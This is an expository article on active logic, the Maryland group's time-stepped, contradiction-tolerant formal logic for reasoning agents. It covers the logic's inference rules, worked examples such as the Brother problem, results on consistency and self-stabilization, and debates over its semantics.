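# Active logic: step-by-step reasoning in time that tolerates contradictions

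## Why an agent's logic should track time and survive contradictions

Active logic is a family of formal logics for agents whose reasoning takes time. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, Don Perlis and colleagues at the University of Maryland have developed it since the late 1980s, at first under the name step logic. At each step of its clock, the agent applies every rule it has, once, to the finite set of beliefs it held at the previous step, and the results always include a new belief about what step it is now. If the agent holds both a sentence and its negation, it records the contradiction and stops carrying the two forward, while the rest of its reasoning continues. The group's introduction, *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, lists two further traits: the agent keeps a history of its reasoning, and it can reason about that reasoning.

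### Explosion, omniscience and defaults

A classical logic has a formal language, which defines what counts as a sentence. Some sentences are axioms, and inference rules allow new sentences to be derived from others. The most important rule here is modus ponens, which lets one infer Q from P and P → Q ("if P, then Q"). A theorem is any sentence that can be derived from the axioms using these rules. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning as a Temporal Activity* (Schwartz, 2014) explains that such systems are monotonic, meaning that a new axiom can add theorems but never remove one.

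The obvious way to model an agent with this machinery, treating its starting beliefs as axioms and everything it believes as theorems, fails as soon as two starting beliefs conflict. Let P be "the vacuum cleaner is in the closet", and let Q be any sentence, say "the kitchen is on fire".

1. P, which the agent believes.
2. ¬P ("not P"), which the agent also believes.
3. P ∨ Q ("P or Q"), from line 1, because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is.
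4. Q, from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out the first part.

The derivation works for any Q, so the agent can also derive that the kitchen is not on fire. Logicians call this explosion, and the early Maryland papers call it swamping. *An Approach to Human-level Commonsense Reasoning*, by Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, classifies active logic as paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not imply every sentence.

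Even when its beliefs are consistent, an agent whose beliefs are theorems already believes everything they imply, however long the proof. This is another problem, called logical omniscience. Schwartz notes that even a fairly simple set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, so no finite computer could store them all, and that people often hold inconsistent beliefs because they have not worked out what follows from them.

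According to Perlis, Elgot-Drapkin and Miller (1991), in *Stop the World—I Want to Think*, omniscience also makes explosion so damaging. An agent that has drawn every conclusion has drawn all the absurd ones too, while an agent that draws a few at a time may notice the contradiction first. Slowness alone would only delay the absurd conclusions, so the agent also needs some way to stop drawing further conclusions from the contradictory beliefs.

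An agent will constantly need to withdraw conclusions if most of what it knows consists of defaults. A default is a rule, such as "birds fly", that the agent applies unless it has evidence to the contrary. It concludes that Tweety the bird flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is an ostrich. Such reasoning is called nonmonotonic because new information can remove a conclusion. *Life on a Desert Island*, a 1987 paper by Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis about a robot alone on an island, suggested that nearly all commonsense rules are defaults.

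The usual formal treatment adds a safety check: if Tweety is a bird, *and it is consistent to believe that Tweety flies*, conclude that Tweety flies. This check is hard to compute because it depends on everything the agent's beliefs imply, and for first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") no algorithm can settle such questions in every case. Perlis and colleagues proposed that the agent instead check whether it has so far thought of anything unusual about Tweety, which only requires searching a finite list. Some of the agent's conclusions will then be rash, and it will routinely run into contradictions.

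### The final tray, and the train

*Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990), the paper that set out step logic in detail, describes the traditional approach, which it objects to, as collecting theorems in a "final tray of conclusions". A reasoner proves P, later P → Q, and later still Q, and each theorem goes into the tray. Logicians then ask whether a sentence is in the tray, not whether the reasoner could have proved it within a given number of steps.

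A real agent may never reach a final set of conclusions. In *Memory, Reason, and Time*, Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991) argued that reasoning has no clear end, that it uses up time and memory, and that a theory of intelligent systems ought to describe what such systems do. They borrowed from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson the picture of a computer individual with a lifetime of its own. What matters about such an individual is its changing set of conclusions. Some conclusions are correct only for a time. The belief "it is now 3 pm" is correct when the agent forms it and wrong a quarter of an hour later, even though no one has made a mistake.

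The group's favourite illustration is the Nell and Dudley problem. Nell is tied to the railway tracks, a train is coming, and Dudley has to work out a rescue and carry it out. Suppose the train is ten minutes away and the best rescue takes seven. If Dudley takes four minutes to find that plan, he has only six left to carry it out, although it would have worked when he started thinking. He could even run out of time while proving that he doesn't have enough. *Step-Logics*, the 1986 paper by Drapkin (later Elgot-Drapkin) and Perlis that first proposed the approach, credits the example to earlier work by Drew McDermott and Andrew Haas.

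James Allen and McDermott had already built influential logics for reasoning *about* time, and Dudley could use either to describe trains and schedules. The 1986 paper argued that he must also reason *in* time. In the earlier logics, the current time does not advance for the reasoner during a derivation, even if the derivation takes four minutes.

The same paper gives a less dramatic example. Two agents must find out whether a conclusion C is true, and each is able to derive it. Each works out that the other can derive C, assumes that the other already has, and so doesn't try. Both confuse what an agent could conclude with what it has concluded by now, a distinction that an omniscient agent doesn't need.

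Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis observed that if Dudley finds a contradiction while planning, he may do best to note it and set it aside, because tracing its source takes time that Nell does not have. So besides being able to repair contradictions, an agent must be able to reason sensibly while one remains unrepaired.

*Vacuum-Logic*, a 1993 position paper by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, gives a tamer example that combines both demands. A cleaning robot must finish vacuuming by noon and has a note that the vacuum cleaner is in the bedroom. The paper sketches the robot's beliefs at 30-second steps. At 11:40:30 the robot concludes that the job will take 18 minutes, and at 11:41 that there is enough time. At 11:42 it finds no vacuum cleaner in the bedroom and decides that the note is wrong. At 11:42:30, with seventeen and a half minutes left, it correctly concludes that it is too late. Its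 reasoning at 11:41 was also correct, but the conclusion stopped being true within the next minute and a half.

Perlis and colleagues reject the objection that thinking time is an engineering problem that faster processors will solve. Some problems are undecidable, so no processor will ever finish them, and arbitrarily fast planning on a machine the size of a robot is very doubtful. People also take thinking time into account, as when a shopper in a hurry compares only a few prices.

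These answers establish that thinking will always take time, but not quite that the logic itself should track time. *Active Logics*, a later survey by Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, gives the better argument for that. An agent might conclude, "I have been working on this chore for 15 minutes and still have not finished it, so maybe I should give up." Whether it may draw this conclusion depends on when it does so and what it has been doing until then. A logic with a fixed set of theorems cannot accommodate such a conclusion, however fast the machine is.

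Another worry is regress: if Dudley must plan how long to plan, he may have to plan that planning too. Perlis and colleagues answered that people rarely need to go up more than a level or so, and that where to stop depends on the problem at hand. In their account, this assessment happens on the same clock as everything else, so the time it takes is at least counted. That seems right, but it leaves open how an agent recognises when to stop. The 1990 paper offered no solution to the Nell and Dudley problem, and work on planning under deadlines came later.

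### What earlier approaches offered

When step logic appeared, AI researchers already had a well-developed tool for handling contradictions, the truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle introduced in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, judged that the seminal idea was an independent module that manages beliefs for a problem solver. The problem solver gives the module general constraints ("if the spark plug is sparking, the rotor is turning") and premises about the case at hand. The module returns what follows and, on request, the premises and constraints that support each result. Suppose a mechanic enters that the plug is sparking and the rotor is not turning. The module derives a special symbol for contradiction, and the chain of support leads back to the two observations, one of which must be withdrawn.

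This worked in practice, and engineers used such systems to diagnose faults, simulate physical devices and solve search problems. The systems were not omniscient. The common method that McAllester describes misses some consequences, which lets it run in time proportional to the size of the constraints, provided they have a suitably simple form. For example, given P → Q and ¬P → Q, it will not find Q, although Q must be true whether P is true or false.

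Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis objected to putting belief revision in a separate module. The main reasoner is idle while the module revises beliefs, even though settling a conflict about birds takes the same knowledge of birds as any other reasoning about them. They wanted a single process to do both jobs. Their argument is about design and does not show that a separate module reaches wrong answers. The train example strengthens it, because the main reasoner does not count the time spent in a separate repair routine.

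Truth maintenance systems could, however, trace a contradiction to its sources, which the step logic of 1990 could not. Its developers hoped to add a mechanism like Doyle's later. The survey *Active Logics* credits Doyle with presenting reasoning as revision and inference together, and criticizes the later formal work that separated them.

Logicians had meanwhile addressed omniscience directly. *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) separated what an agent holds (explicit belief) from all that follows from it (implicit belief). Explicit beliefs obey much weaker conditions, so an agent can explicitly believe P and P → Q without explicitly believing Q.

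Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern extended this in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) to several agents with beliefs about beliefs. They added awareness, so an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes the sentence and is aware of it. Another of their logics splits an agent's beliefs into clusters, rather like frames of mind, and lets one cluster contradict another. This partly contains contradictions, though the logic doesn't track time.

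Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, at Maryland, objected that these logics count fewer conclusions as beliefs but still give the agent all of them at once, without representing the reasoning that leads from one to the next. They also found it unclear why a given sentence should be missing from the awareness set. In their own version, the agent is aware of every complete sentence that occurs inside one of its beliefs. Believing P → Q is therefore enough to make it aware of Q, and its awareness changes as its beliefs do.

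The point about awareness is now somewhat weaker. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, introduced a logic in the Fagin–Halpern tradition that computes awareness from the agent's stock of beliefs instead of stipulating it. The point about time holds against the logics of the 1980s, but timelessness is a fault only for some purposes. A timeless account may be enough for describing an agent from outside. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis said that ordinary logic serves well for modelling a reasoner from afar, but they wanted a logic that the agent itself could run.

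### From a memory model to step logic

The work began with a program. The 1986 technical report *A Memory Model for Real-time Common Sense Reasoning* describes a reasoner that can forget, remember, tolerate some inconsistencies and detect when an assumption conflicts with something else. It is centred on a short-term memory that usually holds eight sentences. A much larger long-term memory supplies associations, and another store keeps a chronological record of whatever has dropped out of focus. Eight was the smallest size that worked effectively across several kinds of task, and larger sizes brought no advantage.

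Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues illustrate this with a program whose short-term memory holds only about four sentences. Given "Tweety is a bird", the program retrieves "birds fly" from long-term memory and infers "Tweety flies" by modus ponens. It then receives the observation that Tweety is an ostrich and retrieves "ostriches do not fly". One cycle later, its short-term memory contains both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly", as the designers intended. Because the memory holds so few sentences, the program can detect the contradiction by inspection. Each belief is also tagged with its source, such as observation or modus ponens, which gives the program grounds for preferring one belief to the other. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede that resolving such conflicts is very hard in general.

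Step logic was an attempt to extract a theory from a working program. In 1986, Drapkin and Perlis proposed studying two theories side by side. The agent reasons with the agent theory, and the scientist uses the outside theory to reason about the agent. For any sentence and any step, the outside theory should allow a proof either that the agent has reached that sentence by then or that it has not. The outside theory has to be consistent, but the agent theory need not be, since it represents a fallible reasoner.

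The agent might be able to refer to its own beliefs, refer to the current time, or retract conclusions. The possible combinations of these three abilities give eight pairs of theories, SL0 to SL7. SL0 has none of them. SL1 has only self-reference, SL2 only time, and SL3 only retraction. SL4 combines self-reference with retraction, SL5 self-reference with time, and SL6 time with retraction. SL7 has all three.

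The plan was only partly carried out. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, a companion paper by Drapkin and Perlis, worked out the simplest, purely propositional case. By 1990 the group had studied only two of the theories in detail: the outside theory for SL0 and the agent theory for SL7. They had also left out the small short-term memory. An SL7 agent has finitely many beliefs at each step, but the number can be large, and Perlis and colleagues admitted to being "litterbugs".

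The name changed gradually. The vacuum-cleaner paper of 1993 still uses "active" and "step" logics interchangeably. By the time of the survey, Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues had settled on "active logic" and explained that the new name accompanied new features. One was the agent's ability to add new expressions to its language as it went along. Another was a limited short-term memory, though the original program had included one from the start.

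## How beliefs change from one step to the next

An SL7 agent starts with an empty belief set. It receives all its knowledge of the world as observations, including generalisations such as "birds fly". Seven inference rules determine what it believes at each step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wrote each rule as two lines, the first showing what the agent needs at step i and the second showing what it then believes at step i+1. In the table, ∧ means "and", and ∀x means "for every x".

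| Rule | Step i | Step i+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clock | (nothing needed) | Now(i+1) |
| 2. Observation | (nothing needed) | P, if the agent observes P at step i+1 |
| 3. Modus ponens | P and P → Q | Q |
| 4. Modus ponens for generalisations | P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) and (∀x)[(P₁(x) ∧ … ∧ Pₙ(x)) → Q(x)] | Q(a) |
| 5. Negative introspection | P is not a belief, but occurs inside one | ¬K(i, P) |
| 6. Contradiction | P and ¬P | Contra(i, P, ¬P) |
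| 7. Inheritance | P, unless P has the form Now(t) or step i contains a record that P was in a direct contradiction at step i−1 | P |

The agent applies all seven rules to step i together, so a belief that first appears at step i+1 cannot serve as a premise until the agent works out step i+2.

Inheritance skips beliefs about the time, so Now(i+1) replaces Now(i) at step i+1. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues give the example of a robot that wakes at 8 a.m., takes one step per second, and believes that it should eat when it is noon. It reaches Now(noon) 14,400 steps later, and only then can it conclude by modus ponens that it is time to eat. In this example, they assume that every rule takes the same time to apply, a simplification they hoped to remove.

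Rule 3 applies to sentences without substituting for variables. Rule 4 substitutes a term for a variable, so from Bird(tweety) and (∀x)[Bird(x) → Flies(x)] the agent infers Flies(tweety). Neither rule keeps its premises in the belief set. Inheritance carries beliefs forward to the next step, and in SL7 the agent retracts a belief only by not inheriting it.

An agent takes two steps to drop a pair of contradictory beliefs. Suppose it believes both P and ¬P at step 10. At step 11 it adds the record Contra(10, P, ¬P), but P and ¬P are still there because step 10 contained no such record to stop them from carrying over. At step 12 the agent drops both, because they cannot both be true and it has no rule for preferring either. Either can come back if some other rule derives it again. The Contra record stays, since it will always be true that the agent held both beliefs at step 10.

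Only a direct contradiction triggers this. An agent can hold ¬P, ¬Q and P ∨ Q indefinitely, although the three cannot all be true. If it later derives P, it stops trusting P and ¬P; if it derives Q instead, it stops trusting Q and ¬Q. Which beliefs it stops trusting therefore depends on the path its reasoning took. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis considered this appropriate for a theory of what a reasoner has actually done.

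A contradiction can lead to bad conclusions even if it lasts only a step or two. Suppose that at step 10 the agent also held P → (¬P → Q), which is a truth of classical logic whatever P and Q are. It would derive ¬P → Q at step 11 and Q at step 12, just as P and ¬P disappeared. SL7 therefore avoids explosion largely because the agent normally has few logical truths to work with. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis claimed only that bad conclusions spread one step at a time, which leaves time to stop them. As future work, they proposed preventing certain rules from using contradicted sentences as premises.

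### Why the agent learns of its ignorance a step late

To reason by default, an agent needs to know what it does not know. The obvious way to write such a default is

(∀x)[(Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x, P)) → ¬P],

or "if I do not believe P now, P is false". To use it at step i, the agent would need ¬K(i, P) among its beliefs at step i. But it can only establish that P is missing by going through those beliefs once they are all in place. Adding ¬K(i, P) to the same set would alter the set that it had just inspected, and the agent would then believe something at step i, namely ¬K(i, P), that was not there when it looked.

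Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis considered whether an oracle could put every such sentence into the set at once. There are infinitely many sentences that the agent does not believe at any step, so the belief set would become infinite, and they were committed to keeping it finite. They therefore let self-knowledge lag by a step and rewrote the default as

(∀x)[(Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x−1, P)) → ¬P],

or "if I did not believe P a moment ago, P is false".

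The delay still leaves infinitely many sentences, because there were also infinitely many that the agent didn't believe a moment ago. Rule 5 therefore covers only sentences the agent is aware of, meaning those that already occur inside one of its beliefs and have no variables left to fill in. As Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis put it, "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it." In their 1991 paper, Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues also defended this limit as psychologically plausible.

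Suppose an agent believes at step i that Tweety is a bird and that all birds fly. Neither belief contains the sentence Flies(tweety), because the generalisation contains only Flies(x). Because of the limit, the agent therefore never notes that it did not know at step i whether Tweety flies, and by the time Flies(tweety) appears, the agent believes it.

Rule 5 dates every belief it produces. If the agent does not believe B at step 5, then ¬K(5, B) remains true even if it learns B at step 6, so the agent can keep both beliefs. SL7 also dates contradictions and clock readings, but no other beliefs. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis decided against dating everything because carrying an ordinary lasting belief from step to step would then require a more complicated form of inheritance. SL7 has no rule for positive introspection, which would add K(i, P) whenever the agent had believed P at step i, but suitable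 axioms can have the same effect.

### The Brother problem

In *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1983), Moore set out autoepistemic logic, a model of how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis took their test case from him, in which a person reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it. I don't know of one, so I have no brother." An SL7 agent can check whether it knows of a brother by searching its current beliefs.

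Let B be "I have a brother", and let P be some sentence that implies it, such as "my parents have two sons". In every version of the problem, the agent observes P → B at step i, together with

**Axiom 1:** (∀x)[(Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x−1, B)) → ¬B].

If that is all the agent observes, it cannot derive B. B occurs inside P → B, so negative introspection gives ¬K(i, B) at step i+1. Step i+1 also contains Now(i+1), so Axiom 1 with x = i+1 yields ¬B at step i+2. The agent concludes that it has no brother, which is correct given what it knows.

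If the agent also observes B at step i, rule 5 cannot produce ¬K(i, B), and ¬B never appears. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis conceded that a conventional logic with some means of introspection could reach both results, though it would not represent the steps.

A conventional logic has difficulty when the agent observes P instead of B. The agent's beliefs now imply that it has a brother, but at step i it has not yet drawn that conclusion. The table follows the run that Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis generated with their program, but omits the clock readings and some unused statements about what the agent does not know.

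| Step | What changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| i | P, P → B and Axiom 1 appear | Observation |
| i+1 | B appears | Modus ponens, from P and P → B |
| | ¬K(i, B) appears | B was absent at step i |
| i+2 | ¬B appears | Axiom 1, with Now(i+1) and ¬K(i, B) |
| i+3 | Contra(i+2, B, ¬B) appears | B and ¬B were both present at step i+2 |
| i+4 | ¬B disappears | Inheritance fails, and no rule derives ¬B again |
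| | B remains | Inheritance fails, but modus ponens derives B again |
| | Contra(i+3, B, ¬B) appears | B and ¬B were both still present at step i+3 |

At step i+1, the agent learns that it has a brother (B) and that it did not know this at step i. Both beliefs are true, but the agent uses Axiom 1 to infer ¬B from the second, which contradicts the first.

At step i+4, the agent derives B again by modus ponens because it still holds P and P → B. It cannot derive ¬B again, because that would require combining Now(i+3) with ¬K(i+2, B), and it did believe B at step i+2. It still has ¬K(i, B), which is still true but now too old for Axiom 1 to use.

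The same thing happens if B takes longer to derive. Given P → R, R → S and S → B in place of P → B, the agent would wrongly deny having a brother at step i+2, derive B at step i+3, and drop ¬B two steps later. The mistake lasts until the agent has derived B and noticed the contradiction. This seems acceptable for an agent that cannot wait to see everything its beliefs imply. People are less hasty in deciding whether they have a brother. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis pointed out that people know this through repeated experience over long periods, but did not try to represent that experience.

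B wins here because the agent can derive it again, and evidence of that kind is not always available. Take the agent that had only P → B and Axiom 1, and has long since concluded ¬B. At step 20, someone tells it that it has a brother. Under the same seven rules, this happens:

- Step 20: the agent believes B, from observation, and ¬B.
- Step 21: it records Contra(20, B, ¬B).
- Step 22: both B and ¬B are gone. Inheritance fails for each, the observation does not repeat itself, and Axiom 1 cannot use the agent's ignorance at step 20, since it did believe B then.
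- Step 23: the agent notes ¬K(22, B).
- Step 24: Axiom 1 gives ¬B.

The agent has heard the truth but returned to its mistaken belief. It still has the records of the conflict, but no rule connects them with the observation or gives an observation more weight than a guess based on ignorance. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis warned that their resolution would not generalise as far as they would like, and in a later survey Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues wrote that the successful case worked out "somewhat fortuitously".

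### Containing a conflict and resolving it

A problem also arises when the agent can derive both sides of a contradiction again. Let Q be "I am an only child", and suppose that the agent observes P, P → B, Q and Q → ¬B at step i and has no axiom about its own ignorance.

- Step i+1: modus ponens gives both B and ¬B.
- Step i+2: the agent records Contra(i+1, B, ¬B). Modus ponens gives B and ¬B again.
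- Step i+3: inheritance fails for B and ¬B, but the agent still has all four premises, so modus ponens gives both again. It also records Contra(i+2, B, ¬B).

At every later step, B and ¬B stay in the belief set, and the agent adds another record of the same conflict.

SL7 still contains the conflict, because the agent does not go on to believe that the kitchen is on fire. To resolve the conflict, the agent would have to decide which of B and ¬B to believe, or which premise to give up, and it is no closer to doing so at step i+100 than at step i+2. The containment is also incomplete. If the agent believes that it should buy a present for its brother if it has one, and save the money if it doesn't, it will conclude that it should do both.

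Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wrote that when B and ¬B follow from other beliefs without introspection, blocking the inheritance of the pair is not enough, and the agent must investigate the "roots" of the contradiction. SL7 keeps no record of which premises led to which conclusion, so the agent has no means of doing this.

Their reply was that an agent in a hurry, like Dudley, may do better without a resolution. This is persuasive when the contradiction has nothing to do with the rescue. If it concerns which track Nell is on, he cannot put it aside so easily, and SL7 would not do it for him, because with premises on both sides it would keep deriving both answers. The reply justifies postponing a resolution, but it does not address the problem of an agent that can never reach one.

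A stricter version of the rules, tested in the survey, stops the agent from carrying forward either half of a direct contradiction and restricts modus ponens when its premises are in dispute. In an example much like the one above, the contradiction then no longer appears at every step, but it keeps returning as long as its cause remains.

An agent can keep believing a conclusion after losing its only reason for it. Suppose that the agent derives Q from P and P → Q, and later observes ¬P. The conflict removes P and ¬P but not Q, so the agent continues to believe Q indefinitely.

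Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues dealt with both difficulties by storing with each belief the beliefs used to derive it. When a direct contradiction appears, the agent marks both contradictory beliefs as distrusted, then the premises behind them, then any belief whose derivations all include a distrusted belief. It stops carrying distrusted beliefs forward or reasoning from them. In their example, the agent derives Q both from P and P → Q and from R and R → Q. When ¬P arrives, the agent loses the first derivation but keeps Q because of the second.

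This ends the conflict about the brother, but the agent now distrusts P, P → B, Q and Q → ¬B, because each supports one side of the contradiction. It is left with no opinion on any of the four, although giving up one would have been enough. Choosing the right one takes knowledge of the world, such as which source is more reliable. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues left that choice to each application and accepted that an agent may never make it. They mention the Nixon diamond, a standard puzzle in which Nixon's being a Quaker suggests that he is a pacifist and his being a Republican suggests that he is not. Suspending judgement seems right there, but it is less attractive when the agent has just confirmed the distrusted belief by looking.

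### The dangling time parameter

The successful run of the Brother problem also depends on how the designer writes the axiom. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compared Axiom 1 with

**Axiom 2:** (∀x)[Now(x) → (¬K(x−1, B) → ¬B)].

In classical logic, "if it is now x and I didn't believe B a moment before, then ¬B" is equivalent to "if it is now x, then if I didn't believe B a moment before, ¬B". But the two behave quite differently for an SL7 agent.

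With Axiom 1, the agent needs the current time and its recent ignorance together, at the same step. Axiom 2 lets it use the time first and the ignorance later. In the version where the agent observes P, it has Now(i+1) at step i+1, so at step i+2 rule 4 gives

¬K(i, B) → ¬B.

The i in this sentence meant "a moment ago" when the agent applied the axiom. But without Now(i+1), the sentence is an ordinary conditional about a fixed step in the past. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this i a dangling time parameter. Inheritance carries the conditional forward, because it contains no standalone Now(t) and nothing contradicts it, and also carries ¬K(i, B) forward. From step i+3 on, the agent therefore uses modus ponens to derive ¬B at every step, because it did not know at step i that it had a brother. Since the agent also derives B at every step, a conflict that Axiom 1 would have settled by step i+4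 becomes permanent.

One repair is to replace the axiom with a special inference rule that derives ¬B from Now(i) and ¬K(i−1, B). The rule never produces a conditional with a leftover date. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis thought it safer than Axiom 1 but preferred the axiom, because an agent can reason about a principle it believes but not about one built in as an inference rule. In 1990 they were still looking for a remedy that depended less on syntax.

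In *Two Problems with Reasoning and Acting in Time*, Ismail and Shapiro (2000) describe a similar problem with another agent that has a moving present. Their robot, Cassie, believes, for every time t, that if the fire alarm sounds at t, it should leave the building. If someone then mentions that the alarm sounded earlier, Cassie walks out. Ismail and Shapiro removed the time from this belief and had the reasoning procedure insert the current time whenever it used the belief, a solution that resembles the special inference rule.

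Ismail and Shapiro also considered giving Cassie an explicit statement of the current time, much like Now(t), but rejected it. They thought it awkward at best for an agent to change its mind whenever the clock moves, and they objected that the agent would forget beliefs that had been correct. The second objection has less force against active logic, where a dated record can preserve what the agent believed earlier. Forgetting the old time is also useful, because if a rule written like Axiom 1 requires both Now(t) and "the alarm is sounding at t", an old report of an alarm does not trigger it once the agent no longer believes that it is that time.

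## What has been proved about active logic, and what it costs to run

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis proved that an SL7 agent never contradicts itself if all its observations are logically valid and none of them mention Now. A logically valid sentence, such as "if it is raining, it is raining", is true whatever the world is like, so the agent learns nothing about the world from these observations.

The proof adapts the classical idea of a model, a possible state of affairs in which every sentence of a given set is true. A set that has a model must be consistent. Because an SL7 agent's beliefs change, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis used a sequence of such states of affairs, one for each step, and called it a step-model. In the state of affairs for step i, Now(i) is true, everything the agent believes at step i is true, and K(j, P) is true exactly when the agent believed P at step j. A step-model reflects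 the agent's beliefs and need not match the world.

Suppose all the beliefs at step i are true in this sense. They cannot include both a sentence and its negation, so the agent has no contradiction to record. Modus ponens leads from true premises to true conclusions, and negative introspection gives true beliefs about what was missing. The only belief that becomes false when the clock moves is Now(i), which the agent replaces. The beliefs at step i+1 are therefore also true, and the same argument applies to every later step.

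The condition about Now rules out sentences such as Now(5) → ¬¬Now(5). This sentence is valid, but at step 5 the agent would use it to infer ¬¬Now(5), which is equivalent to Now(5). The agent would then inherit that belief at later steps, because the inheritance rule blocks only sentences of the exact form Now(t).

The theorem shows that the seven rules do not create contradictions by themselves. It covers hardly any agent anyone would want to build, since even "birds fly" is not logically valid, and an agent whose beliefs conflict cannot have a step-model.

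### Recovering from contradictions

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis defined a weaker property for fallible agents. A step logic is self-stabilizing if, whenever the observations stop, the agent's belief set eventually becomes and remains consistent, however contradictory the observations were. They conjectured that there is "a powerful and natural class" of such logics and regarded this as the decisive test of their approach.

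SL7, with its seven rules, is not in the class. The four observations in the only-child example are enough to keep an agent contradicting itself forever. The conjecture also needs the word "powerful", because an agent that forgot everything except the time would be self-stabilizing but useless. Neither "powerful" nor "natural" has an exact definition, so a theorem could support the conjecture but hardly settle it.

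The survey *Active Logics* gives a partial answer for the version in which the agent stores derivations and distrusts whatever led to a contradiction. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues state that if the observations stop, and none of them contains the agent's own marker for distrust, the agent reaches a step after which it never again holds a direct contradiction. They leave the proof to another work.

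An agent with no direct contradictions among its beliefs can still be inconsistent. Like an SL7 agent, this agent can hold ¬P, ¬Q and P ∨ Q indefinitely, so its logic is not self-stabilizing by the 1990 definition either. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues also had no general description of which beliefs the agent keeps after recovery.

Storing and searching all these derivations at every step takes memory and time. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues conceded that it might take too much of both for mathematics, where proofs are long, or for some scientific reasoning, where many lines of evidence support one hypothesis. They argued that everyday reasoning uses short chains, because people keep checking the world, and that people seldom look for a second proof. For example, someone who sees their truck in the car park does not go outside to try the key in the door. This is plausible, but they supported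 it with examples, not measurements.

### How an inconsistent world can look consistent

Classical models cannot usefully describe an agent with inconsistent beliefs. An inconsistent set of beliefs has no models, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them and counts as a consequence. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, proposed instead to describe how the world seems to an agent that has not yet noticed the contradiction.

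In their example, Fred believes that John is from the Midwest (M), that John is happy (H), and that if John is from the Midwest, he is not happy (M → ¬H). Fred notices nothing wrong because he has not considered the three beliefs together. Anderson and colleagues represent this as a failure to recognise that the two occurrences of H are the same sentence. An apperception function attaches a number to each occurrence of a symbol, starting from zero, which is left unwritten here. It might turn Fred's beliefs into M, H¹ and M → ¬H. Symbols with different numbers count as different sentences, so H¹ can be true while H is false, and the three beliefs become consistent. Some relabelling always makes the beliefs consistent, since giving every occurrence its own number breaks every connection between the sentences.

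The agent's beliefs about itself need no relabelling, because "Fred believed at step 5 that John is happy" and "Fred believed at step 5 that John is not happy" can both be true.

With this device, Anderson and colleagues define what an agent may conclude in one step. A set of sentences is a one-step active consequence of the beliefs at step t if some single relabelling makes those beliefs consistent and the set meets two conditions:

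- Each of its sentences about the world follows classically from the relabelled beliefs, leaving out any that directly contradict each other when one ignores the labels.
- Each of its sentences about the agent is correct at step t+1. Examples are Now(t+1), K(t, P) if the agent believed P, and Contra(t, P, ¬P) if it believed both P and ¬P.

Suppose Fred holds his three beliefs at step 5. Under the relabelling above, H¹ and ¬H are one-step consequences, so he may believe both at step 6. They contradict each other directly once the labels are ignored, so Contra(6, H, ¬H) follows at step 7. Contra(5, H, ¬H) never follows, because ¬H was not among his beliefs at step 5, although those beliefs implied it.

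Anderson and colleagues then compare this with classical consequence. The two notions agree exactly if the beliefs about the world are consistent and neither those beliefs nor the conclusions carry labels. The restriction on labels is needed because an agent can relabel P as P¹, which does not follow classically from P.

They also prove that explosion is unsound in active logic. A relabelled belief set is always consistent, and a consistent set cannot imply a self-contradictory sentence such as ¬(P → P). So at least one sentence does not follow from a contradiction, which is all the definition of a paraconsistent logic requires. An agent's designer would want a stronger result, that a contradiction about John also does not imply unrelated sentences that could be true, such as "The kitchen is on fire".

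### Hovold's objection

An earlier version of the semantics had this weakness. In *On the reasoning of real-world agents*, Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues used relabelling, which they called perception functions, but reset all labels to zero after each step. Hovold (2005) showed in *On a Semantics for Active Logic*, a master's thesis at Lund University in Sweden, that these resets made explosion possible again.

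Take an agent that believes P, P → Q and ¬Q, and let R be any sentence whatever.

| Step | The beliefs, as relabelled | New conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| t | P¹, P → Q, ¬Q | Q → R, from ¬Q |
| t+1 | P, P → Q, ¬Q¹, Q → R | R, from P, P → Q and Q → R |

The inference at step t is classically sound, since Q → R is true whenever Q is false, and both relabelled sets are consistent. But the agent relies on ¬Q at step t and on Q at step t+1, and after the reset nothing shows that Q → R was derived from ¬Q.

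Anderson and colleagues accepted the objection and gave two replies. The first was to let labels persist. P¹ then stays separate from the P in P → Q, so the agent cannot reach Q at the second step.

This reply needs a condition that is missing from the 2008 definition, which lets an apperception function give any occurrence any number, including zero. At step t+1 the function could therefore turn P¹ back into P and ¬Q into ¬Q¹, and R would follow again. The theorem about explosion would still hold, because ¬(P → P) still cannot follow, but the agent could again conclude that the kitchen is on fire. Requiring that occurrences, once given different labels, never share a label again would prevent this.

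Lasting labels also weaken the agent's reasoning, because each separation removes inferences it could otherwise make. In the extreme case, the agent can derive only tautologies and trivial elaborations of what it already believes. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that an agent working this way might soon run out of interesting things to conclude.

Their second reply was to keep the resets and leave out the rule for deriving A → B from ¬A. Their simplest example is an agent with rules for the clock, direct contradictions, positive introspection, inheritance and modus ponens. They thought this agent was somewhat limited but adequate for many practical purposes, and did not settle which larger sets of rules would be safe.

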